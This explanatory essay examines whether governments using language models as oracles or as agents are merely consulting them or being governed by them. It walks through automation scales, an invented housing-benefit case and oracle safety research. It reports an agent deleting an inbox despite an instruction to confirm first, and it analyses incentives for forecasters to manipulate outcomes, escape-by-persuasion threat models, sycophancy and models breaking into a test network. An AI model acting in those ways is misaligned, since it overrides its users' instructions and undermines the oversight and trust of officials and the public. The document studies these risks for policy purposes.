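# Oracles or agents: advisory and decision-making roles for large language models in government

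## Oracles, agents and the difference between advice and decision

Public authorities increasingly use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions from the public, summarise files and draft letters. This raises the question of whether a government can consult a language model without being governed by it. Some people think it clearly can, because a chatbot only responds to what a person types. Others want more autonomous systems to act on the state's behalf.

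Much of the disagreement comes from the word "AI", which covers very different systems. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, checked 91 much-cited papers on AI in government and found that 31% opened with the dangers or promise of one kind of system and then studied another. Officials can make the same mistake when they buy software. Distinguishing systems that answer from systems that act, and advising on a decision from making it, helps to prevent this. These are two separate distinctions, though they are easily confused.

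### What a language model is

A large language model takes text as input and produces a likely continuation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers make one. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it (the "weights") whenever its predictions are wrong. In post-training, developers make the raw model useful by rewarding outputs that people prefer and, for tasks such as mathematics or programming, outputs that pass a check for correctness. When someone types a question, the model continues the text with an answer. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning first.

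Nobody writes down the rules by which a large language model answers. Older government software, such as the benefits platforms that Florida, Texas and California have run, uses eligibility rules that programmers typed in. An expert can in principle find the rule that led to a claim being refused, though thousands of rules together may be more than anyone can follow.

A model is only one part of a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and other software. Two departments could therefore license the same model and end up with very different systems. Staff in one might type questions into a chat window, while the other might give the model a login to the payments database.

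That second arrangement is the beginning of an agent, an AI system that works on a task over several steps and takes actions itself, such as sending messages or changing records. A user states a goal, and the model produces text that names a tool (a search, a database query, an email program) and the details the tool needs. Surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding, runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model as text. The model then produces the next step, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

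New York City's MyCity chatbot, which gave business owners guidance on local rules, is an example of an oracle. Estonia is moving its Bürokratt assistant towards being an agent. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are adding a language model that can query the state's data systems autonomously. They eventually want Bürokratt to coordinate the agents of different government bodies.

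A buyer can learn little about a system from the label "agent" in a contract. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises independence from the user. Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. Suppliers may use the word for a program that calls a single tool, one that pursues a long task alone, or one that changes its behaviour over time. Lassiter and Bent prefer to ask how far a system has each of five features: interaction with its environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. A buyer would do well to ask the same, starting with which records the system can change.

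### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The idea of consulting a machine while keeping it away from the levers is older than ChatGPT. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people. He distinguished four types:

- An oracle answers questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-range aims.
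- A tool is a system that its makers did not design to pursue goals at all, in the way that a spreadsheet has no aims.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had defined an oracle more exactly two years earlier, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), as a system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The exception matters because an answer can itself affect the world, and they thought even a system this narrow would be hard to control.

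Modest versions of these types are already common. Bostrom counted the pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle. A commenter on *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, classed decision-support systems as oracles, satellite-navigation assistants as genies, and self-driving cars as sovereigns. The guide sorts the types by two properties: how far a system pursues goals, and how much control people keep while it runs. By those criteria, even an AI that did ordinary office work without supervision would be a sovereign, and so would a program that worked through a benefits queue on a standing instruction.

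Bostrom thought that the types could ultimately bring about the same outcomes but allowed different precautions. Someone can ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follow them, and the outcome may be the same as a genie would have produced. But people can seal an oracle off from everything except its questions and answers, which they can hardly do with a sovereign, and a person decides whether to act on what the oracle says. For a government, then, the appeal of an oracle depends on whether that person exercises judgement before acting.

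Computer scientists also use "agent" in a wider sense. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applies it to any system that optimises an objective in an environment. This can include a question-answering system with an incentive to influence the world through its answers. The narrower sense, a system that takes actions itself, is more useful for deciding what access to give a program.

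### A scale from options to action

Bostrom's types describe machines, but engineers who study how people work with machines have long described how the two divide the work. The best-known scale for this has ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published it in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, building on a list that Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. The last column below, which is not part of their scale, shows where advice ends.

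| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
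| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer selects to | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The action goes ahead |

Up to level 5, the machine has an advisory role. It produces an answer, and a person with authority decides whether and how to use it. From level 6, it has a decision-making role, because its output can take effect without a person first judging the case. The division is much the same in aviation, where an article on the safety site SKYbrary puts air traffic controllers' decision-support tools at levels 2 to 5.

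A single scale of automation can mislead, though, because a system may automate one part of a task much more than another. Parasuraman and his co-authors separated four jobs that a machine may take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A program that summarises a thousand pages in one automates nearly all of the analysis but doesn't select a decision.

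More recent scales for language-model agents focus on the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the third level, consultant, the person advises the agent. The paper also treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the system's capability. Designers can give a very capable model little autonomy, and a department can give a poor model a great deal if there is no check to prevent it.

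### One claim, four roles

Suppose that Maria Lund, a cleaner with irregular hours, claims housing benefit from her local council. Her rent is 800 a month. Her file holds a tenancy agreement, six payslips and a letter from a hospital. In this invented example, a formula sets the monthly amount from her rent and average income. She applied eight weeks late, but the council may pay for those weeks if it accepts that she had a good reason for the delay. The hospital letter shows that she was a patient for seven of the eight weeks.

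**The model summarises the file.** A caseworker receives half a page that gives the rent and average earnings and notes that the application was eight weeks late. At this stage, only he can decide the amount and whether to allow the late weeks, and he can read the whole file. Selecting a decision is still at level 1 on the ten-level scale. But if the summary leaves out the hospital letter and he reads nothing else, he will probably refuse the eight weeks, and he will believe that the judgement was entirely his own.

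**The model recommends an outcome.** Now the half page ends with a proposal to pay from the date of the application and refuse the earlier weeks. This is level 4, or level 5 if a click on "approve" also sends the letter and sets up the payment. The caseworker can still award the eight weeks, ask Lund for more evidence, or reject the proposal. Until he acts, her claim stays open. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, places this kind of decision support at the second of its five permitted levels and warns that advice can indirectly degrade human decisions. The caseworker has the formal power to change the result, but it takes evidence to show how often he uses it.

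**The model decides unless an official objects.** At level 6, the system schedules the partial refusal and gives the caseworker five working days to stop it. He has the same legal power as before and may see the same screen, but he must now notice the case among all the others and act in time. If he is on leave that week, the refusal goes out without anyone having judged Lund's reason for applying late. The model has a decision-making role here, even though a council might describe the arrangement as keeping a human in charge.

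**The model decides alone.** The letter and the first payment go out within minutes of the application. Depending on the design, the caseworker gets a notice, can look the case up, or never hears of it (levels 7 to 10). Nobody in the office can change the result before it takes effect, though people shaped it earlier when they chose the model, wrote its instructions and set limits on what it could award. People can also correct it later if Lund asks for a review or goes to a tribunal. *Separating Capability from Permission* calls its top level "mind off". At that level, managers set policies and the system makes and executes decisions within them. Failures there count as gaps in governance and accountability, since no person made the error in the individual case.

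The same model could fill all four roles, and the kind of system does not determine the role. Suppose the council uses a plain chatbot with no tools, which returns one word, "award" or "refuse", and an ordinary script copies that word into the payments system. The model has only answered a question, but it has decided Lund's claim. An agent could fetch her payslips from the tax office and fill in every form, yet still leave the decision to the person who signs. A Council of Europe handbook on administrative decisions draws a related distinction between decisions and acts that merely carry them out, which it treats as implementation. An agent that pays Lund after the caseworker has ruled is implementing his ruling.

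This is why saying "it is only a chatbot" cannot settle who governs. That phrase describes the machine but not how the council has arranged for its answers to be used.

### Delegation, discretion and accountability

Three legal and administrative terms turn up whenever people argue about such arrangements.

Delegation means giving someone or something else the power to decide while remaining answerable for how that power is used. A council delegates to its caseworkers every day, and in the third and fourth roles it also delegates, in practice, to a program.

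Discretion is an official's freedom under a law to choose between lawful outcomes. *Discretionary power (Administrative)*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's highest administrative courts, includes the choice of whether to act at all, and ties the choice to the law's purpose and a balance of the interests involved. The formula fixes Lund's monthly amount, but an official has discretion over how to treat her eight late weeks, and a reasonable official could need to read the hospital letter closely.

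Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, be judged on it and bear the consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum that can question the actor and pass judgement. For Lund, the actor is the council and the forum might be a tribunal.

### The order of the checks

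Anyone settling what part a model may take in a decision like Lund's can start by asking whether it only answers questions or can also act. If it only answers, the next questions are what its answers can trigger and how good they are for the task. Officials who have learned to trust good answers may stop checking them, so it is also necessary to look at who decides in practice. A government that wants the system to act needs a reason that justifies letting it act before a person has judged the case, and a law that permits handing over that particular power. It must then be able to monitor, correct and stop the system. Lund must be able to find out who is accountable for the refusal, and to contest it.

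## Does the system only answer questions?

People who see no danger in a government consulting a chatbot usually have an argument in mind, though they seldom spell it out. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea drew on part of it in October 2026. According to Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, he said that he had used Google's Gemini chatbot to check legal facts, not to decide how to govern. In full, the argument runs:

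1. A language model maps an input to an output. It receives text and returns text.
2. It has no will, and so no goals of its own.
3. It does nothing until someone asks it something.
4. Anything that governs must have ends of its own and must act unprompted.

Therefore a government can consult a language model, but a language model cannot govern.

People rarely state premise 4, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

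### Where the argument comes from

Several writers have supplied parts of this argument, and none of them puts forward the whole.

Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith, who wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, deny that AI has a will. In an interview about the book, *Where there's no will, there's no way* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023), they argue that AI always consists of algorithms, that algorithms are applied mathematics, and that mathematics cannot want or intend anything. The will behind ChatGPT, they say, belongs to the people who built it and the people who use it. They also hold that ChatGPT can only respond to prompts, and only to prompts about matters in its training material. They were responding to the fear that machines will take over, not discussing the use of chatbots in ministries.

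*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to claiming that a model only turns input into output. It describes a model as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, like writing, print and libraries, and considers it a mistake to view large models primarily as intelligent agents. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's outputs. Cosma Shalizi, one of the paper's four co-authors, called the models "a new form of information retrieval" on his own site (Shalizi, 2025). The paper reserves the word "agent" for something that can perceive and act on a changing world, revise its picture of that world and design new goals, and it allows that future systems may be more like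 that.

In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson answers a journalist who asked how anyone could tell whether a president with a chatbot was still in control. She says that there is no simple way to monitor good use, and that the more powerful the person, the more it matters that a network of others holds that power to account. In a blog post of May 2023, she had called language models Magic 8 Balls, after the toy that shows a stock answer when someone shakes it. She meant this as a warning, though the comparison seems to help the oracle argument because a Magic 8 Ball governs nobody. She thinks a model produces sensible text only when the prompt supplies enough context, such as a document to summarise, or when the question is a very common one. On her view, a president should not ask it open-ended questions at all.

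### How a chatbot becomes an agent

Building an agent doesn't require a different model from the one in a chatbot. What changes is the software around the model.

Even a plain chatbot runs in a loop. The model takes in a text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. This continues until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The model itself keeps nothing between messages. When a caseworker types a second question, the chat program sends the whole conversation again with the new question at the end. Each round of a conversation therefore has the same form:

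new text = old text + model's output + response from outside

Much of the difference between a chat and an agent lies in the response that comes from outside. In a chat, this is whatever the person types next, while in an agent it is usually the result of a tool that the software has just run.

The invented council that is handling Maria Lund's housing benefit claim could get from one to the other in five steps.

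1. A developer adds a tool that reads. A caseworker asks whether Lund's file is complete. The model calls the search tool with her claim number, and its next output reports that a payslip is missing.
2. The developer adds a tool that writes. The output can now contain a letter to Lund and a line that sends it. The model is still producing text, exactly as before.
3. The software stops waiting for the caseworker between steps and passes each result straight back to the model, up to a limit on steps or cost.
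4. The developer adds memory. The model's weights don't change while it runs, but the software can save a note ("asked for payslip on 3 March, check in 14 days") and add it to the model's input in a later run.
5. The developer adds a trigger. A timer starts the program at two each morning, and a fixed text replaces the caseworker's question: "Work through the open claims."

On 17 March the timer starts a run, and the software adds the saved note to the input. The model finds no payslip in the file, and a reminder goes out to Lund. No official has typed a question since the developer set the timer.

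### Which premises survive

The claim that the model maps text to text remains true at all five steps, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Much of what governments do consists of text, including refusal letters, payment orders, licences and the code that runs a benefits system. If software carries out whatever the model writes, the model can make a payment by writing the order for it.

Whether the model does nothing until asked depends on what "asked" means. If it means that a person has posed a question, the claim is false for any system that runs on a timer or starts when a new file arrives. If it means only that the model has received some input, the claim is true of every language model, but it is equally true of a human caseworker who waits for new cases to arrive.

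The claim about the will is harder, but an official can leave most of it to philosophers. A program can pursue a goal without wanting anything, in the sense that it keeps choosing steps towards a result and tries another when one fails. The council's night-time program pursues Lund's payslip in this sense. The council set that goal, so Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that the program has no goal of its own. But the program still chooses the steps. If it is instructed to clear the backlog, it could close every incomplete claim, which is faster than writing to the claimants, and the council may never have considered that possibility.

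A model with no goals of its own can also serve someone else's. Developers give chatbots extra training, often called guardrails, to steer them away from harmful output. *Generative AI use and human agency* (Bryson, 2025) notes that the same kind of training can favour an adversary's perspective. A ministry that consults a foreign supplier's model has to consider this even if it is certain that the model has no goals of its own.

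Besides denying that such systems have a will, Landgrebe and Smith predicted limits on their capability, and those predictions have held up poorly. They argued that engineers can only build what they can model mathematically, that nobody can fully model a system as complex as the human mind, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible. They thought ChatGPT was confined to what its training material covered and could not deal with truly novel situations. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that month that VP ≠ VNP, settling a problem in the theory of computation open since the late 1970s. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test had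 no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start. But nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that an agent that tries fifty approaches and keeps the one that works is not intelligent, however well it does. They take their definition of intelligence from the philosopher Max Scheler, for whom an intelligent creature responds to a new situation suddenly and without trial and error. That may be right, but it matters little to a council deciding which records to open to a program. The results of 2026 do not refute the claim about the will, since a system can prove a theorem without wanting to, but they do show that nobody can infer from the lack of a will that a system will be unable to carry out long and unfamiliar tasks.

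Farrell and colleagues' position has held up better because it is mainly about what a model is. A model with no software around it is still not an agent in their sense. But the systems that developers now build from such models observe and act on a changing environment, at least a digital one. It is less clear that these systems design new goals.

### Courts also wait for questions

Even if the first three premises were true of some system without qualification, the conclusion would still depend on an unstated premise that whatever governs must have goals of its own and act unprompted. That premise is false of some institutions that everyone counts as part of government.

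A court must wait until someone brings a case. It then answers the questions that the parties put to it, and its judges should apply the law rather than pursue aims of their own. In answering those questions, the court can still evict a tenant or strike down a regulation.

The International Court of Justice, for example, answers questions in two ways. When two states bring it a dispute, its judgment binds them. When the UN General Assembly asks it for an advisory opinion, the same judges consider a legal question in much the same way, but their opinion is generally not binding. The court acts only when asked in both procedures, but it has more power in the first because the states must treat its answer as settling the matter.

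The comparison with courts is limited. Law gives a court its authority, its judges are people who give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. A language model has no such standing unless an institution treats its answers as final. But the comparison does show that a body can be entirely reactive and still govern, so an official can't rule out government by a chatbot just because it waits for questions.

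A system doesn't need a mind to do more than answer questions. Besides print and libraries, Farrell and colleagues compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which have no minds but crucially affect people's lives, sometimes for the worse. One of their examples is central banks before 2008, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. So classifying a language model as a social technology rather than an agent puts it in the same class as the institutions through which states already govern.

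The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland reaches a similar conclusion in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024). He accepts Landgrebe and Smith's case that machines will never have general intelligence but rejects their conclusion that machines will never rule the world. He grants that there may be no literal takeover, but he thinks that a technology's effects on its users matter as much as its capabilities, and he worries in particular about a "degeneration effect". If a benefits office loses the ability to decide a claim without its program, the program has power over the office, whether or not it has aims of its own.

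### Who governs through a standing instruction

Lund's council could be governed by replies in a more ordinary way. Suppose it gives the model one standing instruction, to allow the missed weeks on a late claim if the applicant had a good reason, and software puts the outputs into effect. The model handles 4,000 late claims in a year, and every output is a reply about a single file. But if the model consistently treats a hospital stay as a good reason only for the weeks it covers, Lund and everyone in her position will be paid for seven of their eight weeks. Twenty caseworkers would have disagreed about such cases, and some would have allowed the eighth week because a person just out of hospital needs a few days to deal with forms. The model's reading of "good reason" now works as the council's policy, although no councillor voted for it.

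A defender of the oracle argument can reasonably answer that whoever wrote the instruction governs, and the model is only the means. This fits Landgrebe and Smith's view that the will belongs to the system's makers and users. Bryson draws the practical consequence that AI is never an actor that deserves credit or blame, and that the people who use it are accountable for whatever they produce with it. In her view, blaming AI for something you wrote is as wrong as blaming a pencil.

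This seems right as a claim about accountability. The council can't just tell Lund that the model turned down her eighth week. It also fairly describes what happens when the instruction is precise. If the council had said it would pay only for weeks in which a hospital letter shows the claimant was a patient, anyone could have worked out Lund's result in advance. The people who wrote the rule would have decided her case, and the model would only have applied it.

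"A good reason" is different because the official who wrote those words didn't decide what should happen to someone who was in hospital for seven weeks out of eight, and probably never thought about it. One way to check whether an instruction settles a case is to ask the official to predict the outcome from the instruction alone. If the official has to run the model to find out, the instruction left part of the decision open and the model's output filled it in. Legislatures leave decisions open in the same way when they put "good reason" in a statute and expect tribunals to work out what it covers, and the tribunals are understood to share in governing when they do so.

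The developer's training, any instructions the supplier adds without showing the customer, the council's own text and a caseworker's question can also all shape a single output. "Whoever writes the instruction" could then include a company that Lund's neighbours can't vote out. The defender's answer makes the council responsible for the result, but it doesn't show that the council merely consulted an oracle.

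### Four questions to ask about a system

An official can find out whether a system only answers questions by looking at how it has been set up. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that people need to specify what an agent is, and what it is not, before they can govern it. A council can start by recording the system's model version, instructions, tools and stored data, because a change to any of these may change how the system behaves, even if its name stays the same.

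The questions below follow a division that Bryson has used since her early work on software agents. In her talk slides, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) writes that sensing, action and memory provide agency, and that priorities, meaning what a system does first, provide autonomy.

1. **Who or what starts a run?** It may be an official, a member of the public, a timer, a new file or another program. A supplier who answers "the user" may mean a claimant who has no idea that her email set anything going.
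2. **What can it read, and what can it change?** The evidence is in the logins and permissions that the software enforces. An instruction to the model is only more input text: one user, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, had told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete an inbox. Sending a message counts as a change. Even a web search passes information out, because the search terms leave the building.
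3. **What does it remember?** Saved notes can carry a mistake from one run into the next. They can also make answers personal. Bryson (2025), in *Sense of sentience*, describes how companies keep data about a user's past chats and use it to adjust later output. Two ministers with their own accounts could ask the same question and get different answers.
4. **Does a person with authority read the output before it takes effect?** An auditor can find the moment at which something changes for the claimant and work backwards to see who had read the output by then. Someone who could have looked but had no need to does not count.

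Three systems that the council might buy would give quite different answers.

| | Plain chatbot for staff | Document-search assistant | Public-service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | A caseworker's question | A caseworker's question | A claimant's message, a new file or a timer |
| What it can read | What the caseworker types or pastes | Case files and guidance | Records in several departments |
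| What it can change | Nothing outside the chat | Nothing, if its login is read-only | Records, appointments, letters, perhaps payments |
| What it remembers | The conversation, perhaps notes on the user | An index of documents, perhaps past searches | Notes on each case |
| Who reads the output first | The caseworker | The caseworker | For some actions, nobody |

The plain chatbot only answers questions. Many commercial chatbots also search the web and store notes about their users, so the council should check which of these features its version has and who can turn them on. It should also check who will be asking the questions. If the council puts the same chatbot on its public website, as New York did with MyCity, the first person to read an answer about late claims is Lund. She has no authority over the claim, but the answer may lead her not to apply, and no official will have seen it.

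The document-search assistant also only answers questions, but it takes in far more text. When a caseworker asks about late claims, software finds relevant passages in the council's files and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The caseworker can open the passages and check them, which makes the assistant better suited to legal work than a chatbot answering from its training alone. Bryson makes a similar point about judges. She thinks they need a system that retrieves specific, well-documented cases, and that they cannot base a decision on an approximation of cases they have not seen. The council should check which login the assistant uses to search, because one with broad permissions may let it show caseworkers files they have no right to open.

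The public-service agent acts, but its role can differ from one decision to the next. It might book an appointment without anyone checking, draft a request for a payslip that a caseworker checks before it goes out, and have no access to payments. The council therefore needs to answer the fourth question separately for each thing the agent can change, and it may well need several departments to fill in the last column of the table. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, point out that agents connect to tools and databases across departmental boundaries, and that even an agent for customer queries needs the IT, customer service and data units to work together.

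The answers also go out of date. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies. They found that compliance teams typically became involved when something about a project changed, such as a new kind of data or an added feature, and that few people thought oversight continued after a system was approved. Six interviews in one country can't show how common this is, but an office that works this way depends on someone noticing the change. If a supplier's update lets the search assistant send emails, the council needs to ask all four questions again, and it will only know to do so if the contract requires the supplier to announce such updates.

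## How answers alone can change events

The council's plain chatbot can affect events only through the people who read its answers, but that effect can be large. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, treat this influence on readers as the problem that remains even when an oracle is perfectly isolated from the outside world in every other way.

Their paper assumes an extreme case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent system earns its highest reward by escaping and at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it. They chose this case because a design that is safe under the worst assumptions should be safe under milder ones. A government can have a milder version of the problem, with no prospect of escape, if its system is rewarded for accurate forecasts and people act on those forecasts.

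### Why a reward for accuracy can be a reward for influence

Everitt and colleagues analysed this with a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects and the system's decision and its score have their own symbols. For a question-answering system, the important part of the diagram is a single chain:

answer → state of the world → score

People act on the answer, which changes the world, and the score then depends on whether the answer matches the world. By their rule, a system may have an incentive to influence anything with a path of arrows to its score, once they have removed information that is useless for the decision. The state of the world has such a path, so the system can have an incentive to influence it, and the arrow from the answer to the world gives it a way to do so. A weather forecaster has no such way, because tomorrow's rain doesn't depend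 on the forecast.

"Incentive" here means only that influencing the world would raise the score. Training that raises the score can therefore push a system towards influential answers. The diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but whether one exists depends on the numbers in the particular case. The analysis assumes a perfectly rational system, and no real system is perfectly rational.

Machine learning researchers call this loop "performative prediction". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In one of the paper's examples, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Similarly, if a model predicts that Maria Lund will fall behind with her rent, and the council holds back her housing benefit while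 someone investigates, she may well fall behind, and the council's records will then show that the prediction was accurate.

A forecast can also make itself wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. The measures slow the spread, so the forecast looks wrong in hindsight. An auditor who compared it only with the number of cases would rate it poorly, even though it had helped reduce them.

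### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a finance ministry publishes a model's forecast of the probability that a bank will suffer a run this month. If the published figure is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the true risk is 5%. If it is 30% or more, so many depositors withdraw their money that the risk rises to 98%.

If the ministry published a forecast of either 5% or 98%, the risk would then match the forecast. A forecast of 20% would turn out too high, and one of 60% too low.

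Now suppose that the developer trains the model to make its squared error as small as possible. A run counts as 1 and no run as 0, and the error is the gap between that number and the forecast. If the forecast is *p* and the true risk is *q*, the expected squared error is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

On the right-hand side, (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for getting the risk wrong, and it disappears when the forecast is accurate. What remains, *q*(1 − *q*), measures how uncertain the event is. An ordinary forecaster can't change that part, so the best it can do is report the true risk. Here, though, the forecast changes *q*. For an accurate forecast the expected error is *p*(1 − *p*), which gives:

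- for 5%, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- for 98%, 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196

The forecast that causes the run has less than half the expected squared error of the one that doesn't, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than a small risk of one. The forecast that causes the run also does better under the logarithmic score, the other common choice, with an expected loss of about 0.098 compared with 0.199.

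A better scoring rule helps only in part. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that affect the events they predict. For yes-or-no events, they proved that a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. No rule can guarantee this when there are more than two possible outcomes. Even for yes-or-no events, if several forecasts would be accurate, the rule will still favour either the highest or the lowest. In the paper's bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate.

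The best-scoring forecast may be inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. If both parameters of their example are 0.2, a forecast of 75% heads is accurate. A forecast of 83% raises the true chance only to 77%, so it is inaccurate, yet its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188). The overconfident forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

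An auditor cannot rule out this kind of influence just by checking a system's record. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape events while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. The auditor therefore also has to find out who read the forecasts and what they did next.

### Two remedies and what they cost

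Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs for oracles that are safer to consult. The **counterfactual oracle** earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. A random draw decides whether people see each answer. Usually they do, and the system shuts down with a score of zero before they read it. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automatic process waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. Because the system can't raise its score by influencing readers, it scores best by reporting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

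In the bank example, if depositors who see no forecast are calm, the risk is 5%. The counterfactual oracle reports 5%, the ministry publishes it, and the risk stays at 5%.

This works less well if depositors are already nervous. Suppose rumours have raised the risk of a run to 40% if no forecast is published, although a reassuring figure would still bring it down to 5%. The oracle reports 40%, the ministry publishes that, and the risk jumps to 98%. Publishing the answer has made the forecast badly wrong and a run almost certain, even though the system had no incentive to cause one.

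Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same loss of accuracy when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling. A company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network's published prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

When officials need a warning, the most useful forecast may be one of what would happen if no forecast were made. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which help them prevent the predicted harm. For example, an emergency planner wants to know how much damage a flood would do if nobody prepared, in order to reduce that damage.

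The practical drawbacks are considerable. The ministry must sometimes do without an answer, perhaps during a crisis. It can't ask a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The question must also have an outcome that an automatic process can check within a reasonable time, which rules out much of what ministers want to know, such as which climate policy would work best over a century. Holtman's own version hides the answer only inside the system's model of the world, so officials can always read it. But the system must then predict how people would react to a blank screen, a reaction it may never have observed.

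A **low-bandwidth oracle** can choose only from a fixed list of answers, so that it has no room for a long, manipulative message. The strictest version can say only yes or no. Suppose the ministry asks such an oracle whether there will be a run, publishes the reply, and rewards the system for being right. Depositors treat "yes" like a high forecast and "no" like a low one, so "yes" will be right 98% of the time and "no" 95% of the time. The oracle therefore answers "yes", and the run follows.

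A short list of answers therefore doesn't protect the ministry if one of them is dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the worst questions for such an oracle are those where giving an answer can make an unlikely possibility likely, and they recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The ministry could remove "yes" from the list, but then the system couldn't warn it about a bank that really was failing. The ministry must also finish scoring each answer before asking the next question. Otherwise the system could build a harmful message from parts that are harmless separately.

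Oesterheld and colleagues discuss another approach, which is to hold the observed outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast towards it, and then repeat. If the ministry's first forecast is 10%, the observed risk is 5%, so the next forecast is 5% and stays there. If the first forecast is 50%, the observed risk is 98%, and the forecasts settle at 98%. This training neither favours nor avoids the run, so what happens to the bank depends on the first forecast.

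| How the system earns its score | What it reports | Risk after publication |
|---|---|---|
| On accuracy, after people read the forecast | 98% | 98% |
| Only when nobody reads the answer (calm depositors) | 5% | 5% |
| For a correct yes or no that people read | Yes | 98% |
| By repeated adjustment to the last observed outcome | 5% or 98%, depending on the start | 5% or 98% |

### How far this applies to language models

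Most chatbots aren't trained in a way that creates the bank-run incentive. In pre-training, a model predicts text that people have already written, and nothing it outputs can change that text. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about supervised learning in general. Because the correct answers in training don't depend on the system's answers, the system learns to answer as if its answers had no effect, and it continues to do so after release even if they do have an effect.

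Training a model on human ratings creates a different incentive. A rater usually judges an answer soon after reading it, long before anyone knows whether a bank will fail. Such ratings can reward the model for pleasing the rater, which is one source of sycophancy, but they do not reward it for causing a bank run.

The incentive could return if a developer trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts that people had already read. A ministry might do this without noticing, by publishing a model's economic forecasts every month and training it on the results. Training on past events would be safer, because nobody can change their outcomes. The scoring formula matters less than where the outcomes come from, since language models already train on the logarithmic score, as Oesterheld and colleagues note.

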